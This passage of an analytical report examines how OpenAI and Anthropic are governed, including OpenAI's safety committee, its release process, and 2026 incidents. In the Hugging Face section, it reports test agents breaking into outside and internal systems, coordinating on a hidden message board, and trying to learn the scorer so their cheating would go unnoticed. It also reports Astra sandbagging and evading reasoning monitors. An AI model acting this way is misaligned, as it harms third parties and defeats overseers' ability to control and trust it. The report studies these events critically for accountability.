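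In return for keeping control, the charity gave up its claim on extreme profits. Before the restructuring, it reportedly owned only about 2% of the company, plus everything above the caps on investors' profits. Now all shareholders gain in proportion to their stakes, without limit. If OpenAI becomes very large but not profitable enough for investors to have reached their caps, the charity will probably do better under the new terms. If it does become that profitable, the charity could do far worse. Outsiders can't calculate how profitable OpenAI would have to be for the old terms to be better, because it changed the caps over time and hasn't published them all. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported Zvi Mowshowitz's argument that a fair exchange would have left the charity with more than half of the company. California, though, agreed not to object on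 the condition that the deal was financially fair to the charity.

The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, or about 16.6% a year. OpenAI has not said how many shares the warrant would bring. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed to caution. The effect on any single release is probably small, since a few months' delay would rarely determine the share price in 2040. The Foundation's 26% stake gives it a more immediate interest in growth.

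### On safety, directors may consider only the mission

Directors of a PBC normally balance shareholders' financial interests against the public's. In May 2025, Not For Private Gain objected that this was weaker than the old company's duty, which put the charity's mission above everything else. The attorneys general accepted the objection in part. On safety and security, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission and may not weigh "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". They can still balance interests on other matters, as other PBC directors do.

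Suppose a three-month delay would cost shareholders $5 billion and slightly reduce the chance of a disaster. The directors of an ordinary PBC could decide that the reduction isn't worth $5 billion, but OpenAI's directors have to ignore the shareholders' loss.

The clause rules out one reason for a risky release, but it doesn't settle what OpenAI's mission requires. That mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, so directors can still consider money as a means to it. A director could argue that the $5 billion would pay for safety research, or that a delay would let a less careful rival take the lead. Either argument could be sincere or an excuse.

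It is also unclear what the clause covers, because neither the memorandum nor the company's certificate defines "safety and security". The clause surely covers a decision to release a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, but it is less clear whether it covers how much compute goes to safety research, which military contracts OpenAI accepts, or how it lobbies over AI laws. Not For Private Gain regretted in 2025 that the clause did not explicitly cover lobbying. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) was still asking OpenAI how it interprets the phrase, and whether the SSC had reviewed its contract with the Pentagon.

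The vagueness could help the committee as well as limit it. Under the memorandum, the clause applies to everything the SSC's members do in that role. In *OpenAI*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode recorded in November 2025, host Rob Wiblin said that if the members can decide what counts as safety and security, there is "almost no limit" to the conditions they could put on releases. But if OpenAI's managers decide, they could keep awkward questions away from the committee.

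Two documents that OpenAI has not published probably contain at least part of the answer. One is a board resolution of 15 September 2024 that sets out the SSC's authority. The other is a contract that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI agreed to give the contract to California's attorney general.

The published conditions explicitly let the SSC require measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". The SSC also oversees safety practices in "model development", but nothing in the published text explicitly lets it stop a training run or an internal test. That gap matters because a model can do damage before its release, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into another company's systems during testing in 2026. The approval right may well close the gap, but only someone who has read the contract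 can tell.

### How a model gets released

The SSC becomes involved at the end of a process that OpenAI's managers run. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds: "High", where a model would make an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and "Critical", where it would open a new kind of route to such harm.

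Suppose OpenAI has trained a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. The decision to release it would go like this:

1. Staff run automated tests on the model. They use a version that hardly ever refuses a dangerous request, so that its refusals don't hide what it can do. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a team of OpenAI's own safety leaders.
2. The SAG decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. If the tests don't settle the matter, it can ask for a closer study, which may include outside experts.
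3. If the model has reached High, staff write a second report on the ways someone could use it to cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, and how well those safeguards work.
4. The SAG recommends release, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards inadequate and proposes stronger ones.
5. Altman, or someone he has chosen to act for him, makes the decision. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the SAG's advice as guidance, and the chief executive doesn't have to follow it.
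6. The SSC can require changes to the safeguards or halt the release.

A model at the Critical level also needs safeguards while OpenAI is developing it. The April 2025 framework did not specify them, because OpenAI had no such model and expected to update the framework before it had one.

Under the framework, the person responsible for the business makes the decision after receiving advice from the people who measure the danger. That isn't necessarily a flaw, since someone has to be accountable for the decision. But it means the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is the first body in the chain that doesn't answer to the chief executive.

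The SSC can halt a model even if it meets the company's own thresholds, so it can act on dangers that the framework doesn't track or on test results it doubts. OpenAI also allows itself to lower its safeguards, within limits, if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, and the SSC could block a release on those terms.

OpenAI can also rewrite the framework. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of the company's approach to the most serious risks. By August the company had begun to revise it, after a model called Astra came close to the Critical level in cybersecurity, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Steps 1 to 5 could therefore change at the company's discretion. The SSC's power to halt a release is better protected because it is in the memorandum, and the Foundation must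 tell California's attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority.

### Who sits on the committee

OpenAI's board created the SSC in May 2024, and at first it was hardly independent. Altman was one of its four original members, along with Taylor, D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, and its job was to make recommendations to the full board, according to OpenAI (2024). Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of the US National Security Agency, joined in June. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and studies how AI models fail, joined in August. In September 2024 Altman and Taylor left the committee, Kolter became its chair, and the board gave it power over releases.

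Under the restructuring, Kolter can't sit on the company's board while he is chair, but he can attend all its meetings and gets all the information its directors regularly receive, plus anything extra they receive about safety. This partly solves the problem Toner described, although the chair still sees only what managers give the board.

The conditions also called for a second director who serves only on the Foundation's board. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021. Alignment means making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. He later founded the Alignment Research Center and advised the US government on testing frontier models. He kept that government post, but the Foundation said he would recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and all model evaluations.

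In November 2025 Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who helped write Not For Private Gain's statements, said the choice of the next director would test whether OpenAI took the conditions seriously. Critics could hardly have asked for a better-qualified candidate than Christiano. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that there was a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control over AI in the very near term, and that he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He added that his joining neither endorsed nor criticized OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

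The appointment meets Delaware's condition, which requires two directors who are not on the company's board. California's condition requires "at least one current NFP director", besides the SSC's chair, to serve only on the charity's board. If "current" refers to October 2025, appointing a newcomer was not enough, and one of the existing directors should have left the company's board. This makes a small difference, because a newcomer adds an independent voice without reducing the number of directors who serve on both boards.

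### The case for the design

OpenAI's leaders argue that the charity now has both money and control of the company. They say the company can raise the capital it needs, and the charity can spend its share on health and on making society more resilient to AI. Taylor called the result "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry". He thinks the business and the charity reinforce each other, because the charity has more to give away as the company succeeds.

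The charity's control is also unusually durable, because the Foundation could sell every ordinary share it owns and still appoint the whole board. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026), Bracy and Orson Aguilar pointed out that buyers of OpenAI's shares would be putting money into a company whose controlling body must put its mission ahead of the share price. For anyone worried about safety, that duty is the main attraction, but it is a risk to investors. Bracy and Aguilar, who belong to a coalition of charities and unions, wanted financial regulators to make OpenAI spell out that risk.

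The conditions are harder to escape than a promise on a website, because OpenAI can't cancel the memorandum without the agreement of California's attorney general. A court in San Francisco would hear any dispute, though it's unclear whether anyone would bring one. Whitmer called the deal clearly better than the December 2024 plan, but worse than what OpenAI should have been. His biggest regret was that the charity no longer has the exclusive right to govern AGI if OpenAI builds it. The company can now sell AGI like any other product, subject to the safety conditions.

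### The case against it

Critics mainly object that the charity and the company have almost the same directors. OpenAI's published list names eight Foundation directors, and three more have been appointed since July 2026, for a total of eleven. Unless someone has since left, nine of them also sit on the company's board. When the Foundation's board considers whether to dismiss the company's directors, those nine are deciding about their own seats.

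OpenAI says the overlap is deliberate and avoids "fragmented governance". Directors who know the business can ask better questions, and two boards in conflict could paralyse a company. But Not For Private Gain argues that if the directors are loyal mainly to the company, the Class N shares would do little for the mission and would mainly protect the directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft.

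The overlap extends to the SSC. As far as is publicly known, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman were still members when Christiano joined, and all three also sit on the company's board. If the committee decides by majority, Kolter and Christiano need at least one of them to halt a release. The mission-only clause binds all five members, but to follow it, those three have to set aside the company's success, for which they are also responsible.

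Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in 2026, run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI, according to Not For Private Gain. The company's own board decides whether a director with such a tie counts as independent.

Staffing may be a more practical weakness. The SSC's part-time members oversee a company with thousands of employees. Whitmer said that leaving the job to a few volunteer directors without staff would be "a big failure mode". Ten months later, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had hired anyone to help with oversight, although it had hired people to run its grants. The Foundation also had not appointed a chief executive. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in May 2026 that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and called the charity a "grantmaking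 organization".

The Foundation could fix this. Under the memorandum, it can ask the company for staff, research and access to models at no cost, and if the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The committee may already be using OpenAI's employees in this way without announcing it. But these employees would be checking their colleagues' work, often while holding shares in the company, so they would be a poor substitute for people who work only for the committee.

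Even a well-staffed committee would face the pressure that defeated the board in 2023, because employees can still threaten to leave and the returns on their shares are no longer capped. But the SSC can take a much milder step than the old board did, by holding back one model until the safeguards improve. Staff would probably accept a few weeks' delay far more readily than the loss of their chief executive. Kolter testified in 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested a delay and met no pushback.

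## Did OpenAI's oversight work when it was tested in 2026?

Zico Kolter told a court about the two delays on 12 May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Until then, outsiders had no evidence that the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) had ever delayed a model. OpenAI's oversight faced two harder tests that summer. In July, OpenAI's models broke into another company's computers, and in September, OpenAI released a model that had reached the highest danger level in its own safety framework.

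### What came out at Musk's trial

Musk wanted $150 billion in damages, a reversal of the restructuring, and the removal of Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. After three weeks of testimony, nine jurors rejected his claims in two hours. They found that he had missed a three-year deadline for suing and did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, according to Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the case, and Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, DW reported.

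The testimony is more useful than the verdict. In late 2025, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the SSC had ever used its power over releases, according to the news agency UNB. Under oath, he said that besides the two formal requests, the committee had "many other times" asked for information or more data before its final review, and that this had also delayed models. These informal delays may matter more than the formal ones, because the committee can slow a release by asking questions, without openly opposing the chief executive.

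Kolter did not say which models he meant, how long the delays lasted or what OpenAI changed as a result. A delay could have been a two-day wait for a missing test result or a two-month wait for better safeguards. His testimony shows that managers cooperate with the committee at least sometimes, but not how they would respond to an expensive demand.

The trial also produced evidence about the outside interests of OpenAI's leaders. Altman holds more than $2 billion of stakes in companies that have done business with OpenAI, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year after the restructuring, lists several of these interests:

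- **Cerebras**, a chip maker, signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the restructuring. Altman, Brockman and Adam D'Angelo own shares in it.
- **Helion**, a fusion energy company in which Altman's stake is worth about $1.7 billion, has been negotiating to sell power to OpenAI.
- **Sierra**, a software company run by OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, is a business partner of OpenAI.

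Altman denies wrongdoing and says he follows company rules on avoiding conflicts, Outlook Business reported. Some of these stakes gain value when OpenAI buys more chips and electricity, and a long pause in training would reduce its need for both, though none of the stakes gives anyone a reason to want a badly tested model. D'Angelo's stake matters most because he has also served on the SSC. Directors must consider only the mission when deciding on safety, so he is not allowed to take his stake into account, but nobody outside the meetings could tell if he did.

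### A second, narrower framework

In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework alongside its Preparedness Framework. It wrote the new document to comply with SB 53, California's frontier AI law, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Not For Private Gain compared the two frameworks.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
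| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Largely left out |
| A model that reaches the Critical level | OpenAI stops developing it further | No such promise |
| Outside testing | OpenAI works with third parties to test models and safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Who judges thresholds and safeguards | The Safety Advisory Group | Does not give the group this job |
| Penalty for breaking it | None of its own | Penalties under SB 53 |

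Not For Private Gain calls the new framework "watered-down" and says it casts serious doubt on OpenAI's commitment to whatever the framework leaves out. That may be too harsh. Any company would be careful about its promises in a document that could get it fined, and OpenAI did not withdraw the older framework, which it relied on three months later when it slowed work on a new model. Still, OpenAI made its strongest promises in the document that is harder to enforce. The gap over internal models soon mattered, because the July incident happened during internal testing and mainly involved a model OpenAI never intended to release.

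### Who knew what before the Hugging Face break-in

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs an online platform where developers share AI models and data. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. They were working on very hard problems, some perhaps unsolvable, and looked for a way to get a passing grade. About 700 agents (copies of a model working on their own) took part, running code on 41 Hugging Face servers and copying four private collections of code. Agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

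An unreleased research model did most of this, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the dates when staff noticed something and describes how they responded.

| Date | What staff knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents getting onto the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not learn how significant this was |
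| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to a hacking test and found that agents were using a message board | Advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5–6 July | Agents had crashed an internal server after taking administrator control of it | Rebuilt the server and closed the gaps they knew about |
| 7 July | The repairs were in place | Restarted the hacking tests |
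| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | Asked, as a customer, whether it affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led investigators to the agents, and then to Hugging Face | Stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, ten weeks after the first message on the board and eight days after the attack ended.

The decision on 27 June is easier to understand than it looks in hindsight, because a model taking a hacking test is supposed to try to hack things, and suspicious activity might have looked like a sign that the test was working. Restarting the tests on 7 July is harder to defend, because responders knew by then that agents had taken over part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The agents were back on the internet within a day.

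On-call staff found the message board on 27 June, but a week later the leaders dealing with the crashed server did not know the board existed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while the technical report, published the same day, says only that they "could have". OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

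OpenAI also failed to monitor these tests with software it already had, which reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. It was using the software on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Such monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used to run the monitored models, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI does not give this added compute as its reason for leaving the tests unmonitored.

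In another case, staff did pause an unreleased model after it escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI disclosed this the day before it admitted the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, though Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious.

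### Was the safety committee told?

In its first disclosure on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it was "regularly briefing" the SSC on emergency controls. Three days later a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the committee was overseeing the company's review. So the SSC was involved soon after OpenAI discovered the attack.

It is unclear what the committee knew before then. In September, Not For Private Gain was still asking whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes. Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked Altman when the committee had learned of the breaches and whether the company had rejected any of the committee's recommendations.

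The committee probably did not know about the message board before the attack, since the leaders responsible for handling such incidents did not know either. If so, the committee's legal powers could not have helped. The committee can halt a release, but OpenAI was not planning to release the research model, and the committee's part-time directors could not have objected to a test they had not been told about.

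The committee could still have reduced the risk in advance. Its remit includes safety practices during model development, so it could have asked which dangerous tests OpenAI ran without monitoring, or required managers to report every escape. It may have done so and received poor answers, which would suggest that managers failed the committee, or it may never have asked, which would suggest that the committee was too passive or understaffed.

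### Outside investigators got one week

OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate independently. It gave them interviews with staff and about 1,300 records of agents' work, including the models' raw reasoning. METR said this set "an excellent precedent". On 26 August, METR and Redwood published a 91-page report that corrected a common account of the attack. They found that most of the agents involved already knew how to produce the test's answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could hide their cheating.

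But OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. That period includes the attack but not the sightings in May, the alert on 27 June or the server crash. The investigators could explain how the agents behaved, but OpenAI kept the job of explaining why its staff had missed the warnings, and it was still reviewing that question when it published its technical report.

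Blumenthal accused OpenAI of limiting the audit. He also cited researchers who had since found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, written over several weeks by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. According to his letter, the researchers suggested that OpenAI knew about the site by June. Blumenthal is not a neutral critic, since he is sponsoring a bill that would make independent audits compulsory, but the website is a good example of what a one-week investigation can miss. MacKenzie reported in *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* that a coalition of AI policy and safety leaders had asked the Trump administration for an independent investigation.

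### Astra reaches the Critical level

After the attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Some of that training was for Astra, its next major model, which was not involved in the attack.

Then Astra raised a separate problem. On 7 August OpenAI said it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical if it can do either of two things without human help at each step:

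- find and exploit previously unknown flaws, of every degree of severity, in many well-protected critical systems
- devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal

Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* noted that some experts thought OpenAI's models had already shown this in July. OpenAI's own technical report partly supports them, since it says the incident showed that agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments". OpenAI could reply that the framework rates individual models, whereas the attack involved hundreds of agents working together, some with far more computing time than any customer gets. Even so, the research model that led the attack seems to have come very close to meeting the second condition. An earlier rating might not have changed much, because OpenAI had already paused much of the relevant training.

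In response to the August finding, OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and extended monitoring to all uses of Astra that involved tools. It also told the White House that it would delay the release. This may have been the first time a frontier lab committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

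The delay was short, though. OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August and confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning.

During those weeks OpenAI was also working out what safeguards a Critical model needed, because the Preparedness Framework still did not specify any. OpenAI had not revised the framework since April 2025, although it had promised to review it at least once a year. On 18 August it said it would update the framework, but it had not done so when Not For Private Gain published its assessment shortly before the release.

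As a result, OpenAI decided how much protection would be enough while it had a nearly finished product waiting. Setting the standard in advance would have made it harder to weaken once a release depended on it. Nobody could have written detailed safeguards in 2025 for a model that did not yet exist, but OpenAI could have said, for example, what evidence it would need or who outside the company had to agree.

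It is also debatable whether OpenAI kept its promise to stop developing a Critical model. It slowed down but continued smaller-scale training, and it restarted the large run for future versions of Astra before publishing the final rating. OpenAI would argue that the new safeguards were in place by then. The strength of that argument depends on how good the safeguards were, and most of the evidence comes from OpenAI's own tests.

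OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that when researchers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. It also describes a simulation based on the July incident, with tempting targets around the assigned task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI initially gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities.

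These are large improvements, but Astra is also harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When researchers told Astra to do badly on a test on purpose, it could do so without the monitors noticing. OpenAI points out that most of these findings come from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks fewer rules overall. Still, good behaviour in tests is slightly less reassuring when a model can hide its intentions. Weaker monitoring is also awkward to accept two months after an attack that OpenAI estimates reasoning monitors would have caught early.

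The SSC exists to review decisions like this one. Senior managers are supposed to brief it on safety evaluations for major releases, according to The Decoder's account of the rules set in 2024. OpenAI did not mention the committee in its announcements about Astra on 7 August, 18 August, 1 September and 3 September. The committee may have asked for the delay, approved the new safeguards or demanded stronger ones. Outsiders can credit OpenAI with slowing down, but they can't tell whether the charity's oversight had anything to do with it.

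### What followed

On 11 September, Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026. "Given everything happening with safety," he said, it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). Safety can't be the whole explanation, because a 2027 date was reported in June, before the Hugging Face attack. The reported reason then was that Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion (Stan, 2026, *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*). Safety may have become a sincere second reason to wait, but the delay is weak evidence that OpenAI gave up money for safety, since it had apparently planned to wait anyway.

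OpenAI's first yearly report on its mission, a condition of the restructuring, was due around the end of October 2026. The company had not published the report by early September. Not For Private Gain asked that it cover when the Safety and Security Committee had used its powers, how managers had told the committee about incidents, and what staff and money the committee had. OpenAI could disclose most of that without helping a competitor or an attacker.

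Not For Private Gain's scorecard is milder than its commentary. Of the 20 conditions it checked, it rated 13 as met or presumably met and none as definitely broken. It rated three as potentially broken: that directors consider only the mission on safety issues, that the company gives the charity enough resources, and that most company directors are independent. The *OpenAI Report Card* is harsher and less careful. It says OpenAI removed safety from its mission during the restructuring, whereas Not For Private Gain lists the mission as unchanged since then. Both groups infer from the July incident that the company may be neglecting its duty to put the mission first. The incident shows poor monitoring and communication, but a company can make those mistakes without deliberately choosing profit over safety.

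In November 2026 OpenAI began letting outside evaluators carry out assessments inside the company. This could fill the biggest gap that the summer exposed, because people working inside the company are more likely to notice an ignored alert than people who receive selected records afterwards. How much it helps will depend largely on the terms the evaluators work under. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what it published. Evaluators who need such approval can still help OpenAI find its mistakes, but the public might not hear about them. If evaluators could also report directly to the SSC, it would no longer have to rely on managers to learn what was happening in the company's own tests.

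## Who controls Anthropic: its founders, its trust or its shareholders?

Unlike OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, the trustees who oversee Anthropic have no written power to halt a model's release. They influence the company mainly by choosing four of its seven directors. The founders choose the other three, and since the November 2026 listing they have held a narrow majority of the general shareholder vote. Public shareholders can rarely decide anything. If every board seat is filled, the trust's four directors could outvote the founders' three. But the founders run the company and can overrule the trust if enough employees support them, so they probably have more power than the trust.

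### Five classes of shares

Anthropic has five classes of common stock and sold only Class A to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before the listing, gives the terms.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other shareholders | General matters, including three directors; 49.9% of that vote in total | Yes |
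| E | Employees, except the co-founders | A few specified matters | No |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders (one share) | The same general matters as Class A; 50.1% of that vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | The election and removal of four directors | No |

Before the listing, Anthropic's leaders had no extra voting power. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* cites two people familiar with the plan, who said Class F would help insulate the founders from outside shareholders.

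The seven founders who control the Class F share are Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela, the president and board chair; and Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. Ben Mann isn't in the group, although Anthropic says it is "still fair" to call him a co-founder, as Dina reported in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (2026).

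A majority of the seven decides how to vote the share, so Amodei needs three other founders to agree with him. This spreads power more widely than at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg alone casts most of the votes. A founder can lose membership by leaving Anthropic, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report.

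The Class F share keeps 50.1% of the general vote however many new shares Anthropic issues. The founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, so together they cast slightly more than 50.1%. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. Founders normally lose votes when they give away shares, but Lichtenberg calculates that an Anthropic founder could give away 98% of their stake and still have a say over the Class F share.

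At the listing price of $83, each founder's Class A shares were worth about $20 billion, or $4 billion after the pledged gifts. The pledge reduces but doesn't remove the founders' personal reasons to put profit first. A higher share price would also increase what they could give to charity.

Anthropic has put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund. They were worth about $70 billion at the listing price. The fund can give money to charities or support Anthropic's mission in other ways, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report. The fund's shares carry no general vote, so it has no part in choosing directors.

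Unlike the OpenAI Foundation with its 26% stake, Anthropic's trust gains nothing when the company's share price rises.

### How the trust can lose its majority

The trust has had the right to elect four directors since February 2026, according to Zinner. The two Amodeis hold two of the three seats the founders can fill. When Reuters saw a draft of the filing in September, Anthropic had not yet named the third director.

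The trust has the right to elect a majority of Anthropic's board, but it didn't have a majority in early October. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer loops, lists the trust's directors at that time: Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The fourth seat had been empty since May, when Jay Kreps resigned.

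The trust gained its majority on 14 April, when it appointed Narasimhan as its fourth director, and lost it about five weeks later, when Kreps left. The trust then had three directors and shareholders had three: the Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi, whom earlier investors had elected. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties, so Dario Amodei would have won any vote that split along those lines from late May to early October. There is no sign of such a split, and the trust could have restored its majority by filling the seat.

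Another rule could have a similar effect. Zinner notes that one of the trust's four seats requires an additional approval. Without it, the trust would have only three of the board's seven seats, so anyone outside the trust who can refuse that approval could prevent the trust from controlling the board.

The trust's right to elect most directors also makes Anthropic a controlled company under the rules of Nasdaq, where its shares trade. Anthropic therefore doesn't need a fully independent committee to nominate directors, and it has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee, according to another Reuters report, carried in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

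### Who the trustees are and how they get the job

The trust has room for five trustees, who choose new members by majority vote. They serve one-year terms and can renew them indefinitely. Before appointing someone, they must notify the board's nominating and governance committee, on which Daniela Amodei sits. This gives a founder a chance to object but not a veto.

Anthropic must also notify the trust before taking certain major steps. Under the charter that loops examined, these included transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. The trustees could then ask their directors to intervene, or replace them, before the company acted.

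Only one of the first five trustees, whom Anthropic introduced in 2023 in Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, was still serving in October 2026.

| Trustee | Background | 2023 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil "Buddy" Shah | Global health and charity evaluation | Yes | Yes, as chair |
| Paul Christiano | AI alignment research | Yes | No |
| Jason Matheny | Security and technology policy | Yes | No |
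| Kanika Bahl | Health programmes in poor countries | Yes | No |
| Zach Robinson | Leadership of a charity in the effective altruism movement | Yes | No |
| Richard Fontaine | National security policy | No | Yes |
| Ben Bernanke | Economics; former head of the US central bank | No | Yes |
| Christopher Stubbs | Physics; scientific advice on national security | No | Yes |

The fifth position was vacant. The trust has lost its only alignment specialist, Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's safety committee. The trust's newer members know more about government, the economy and national security. Anthropic still lists AI safety among the trustees' areas of expertise, but none of the four built a career in it.

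How much this matters depends on what the trustees do. They have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Apart from giving advice, their job is to find good directors and remove bad ones. Running an institution that has to make unpopular decisions under political pressure may have prepared Bernanke for that better than studying neural networks would have. But trustees also have to recognise when a director has misjudged a technical risk, and they may need help with that from someone who doesn't report to Anthropic's managers.

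The trust's directors haven't filled the gap. Liddell and Narasimhan made up the board's safety and risk committee in October 2026, and neither is an AI researcher. Narasimhan has, however, run a company that must prove its products are safe before selling them, which is useful background for judging evidence about a model.

### How the founders could overrule the trust

In 2023 Anthropic described the trust as an experiment and allowed a large enough supermajority of shareholders to change or undo the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required share of the vote rose as the trust gained the right to elect more directors, because Anthropic expected that by then there would be less need for corrections and more at stake. Anthropic did not publish the percentages.

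The charter in force just before the listing contained no such override. It allowed the Class T share to become an ordinary share, but only if the trust and supermajorities of several share classes agreed. loops inferred that any way of acting without the trustees must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published at that point.

The listing gave employees a formal say in these decisions. Class E shares give them a vote on a limited set of matters, including certain protections in the company's structure. Mowshowitz concludes from the registration statement that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Stokel-Walker says only that changing the structure requires "substantial agreement from a variety of parties".

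The share of employees who must agree makes a large difference. Popular founders could probably win a simple majority, but if they needed four-fifths of employees, just over a fifth could protect the trust by refusing.

Under the 2023 rule, investors with voting shares could have decided whether to remove the trust. Now the people who work at Anthropic have the most influence over that decision. This protects the trust from outside shareholders, who could no longer remove it without the founders. It is less protected from the founders themselves, who know and employ the staff and can make their case to them every day.

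### If shareholders want a faster release

If Anthropic held back a model for six months and its share price fell by a third, the founders could vote down a resolution calling for the model's immediate release, even if every Class A shareholder outside the founding group backed it. The founders could also block an attempt by shareholders to replace a director. Anthropic warned in its filing that Class A shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote.

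Public shareholders have influence only when the founders are divided. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Say three founders support the resolution, three oppose it and one abstains. If 70% of Class A votes favour it, so do 70% of the Class F votes, and the resolution passes. Even when the founders are divided, public shareholders could elect at most three of the seven directors.

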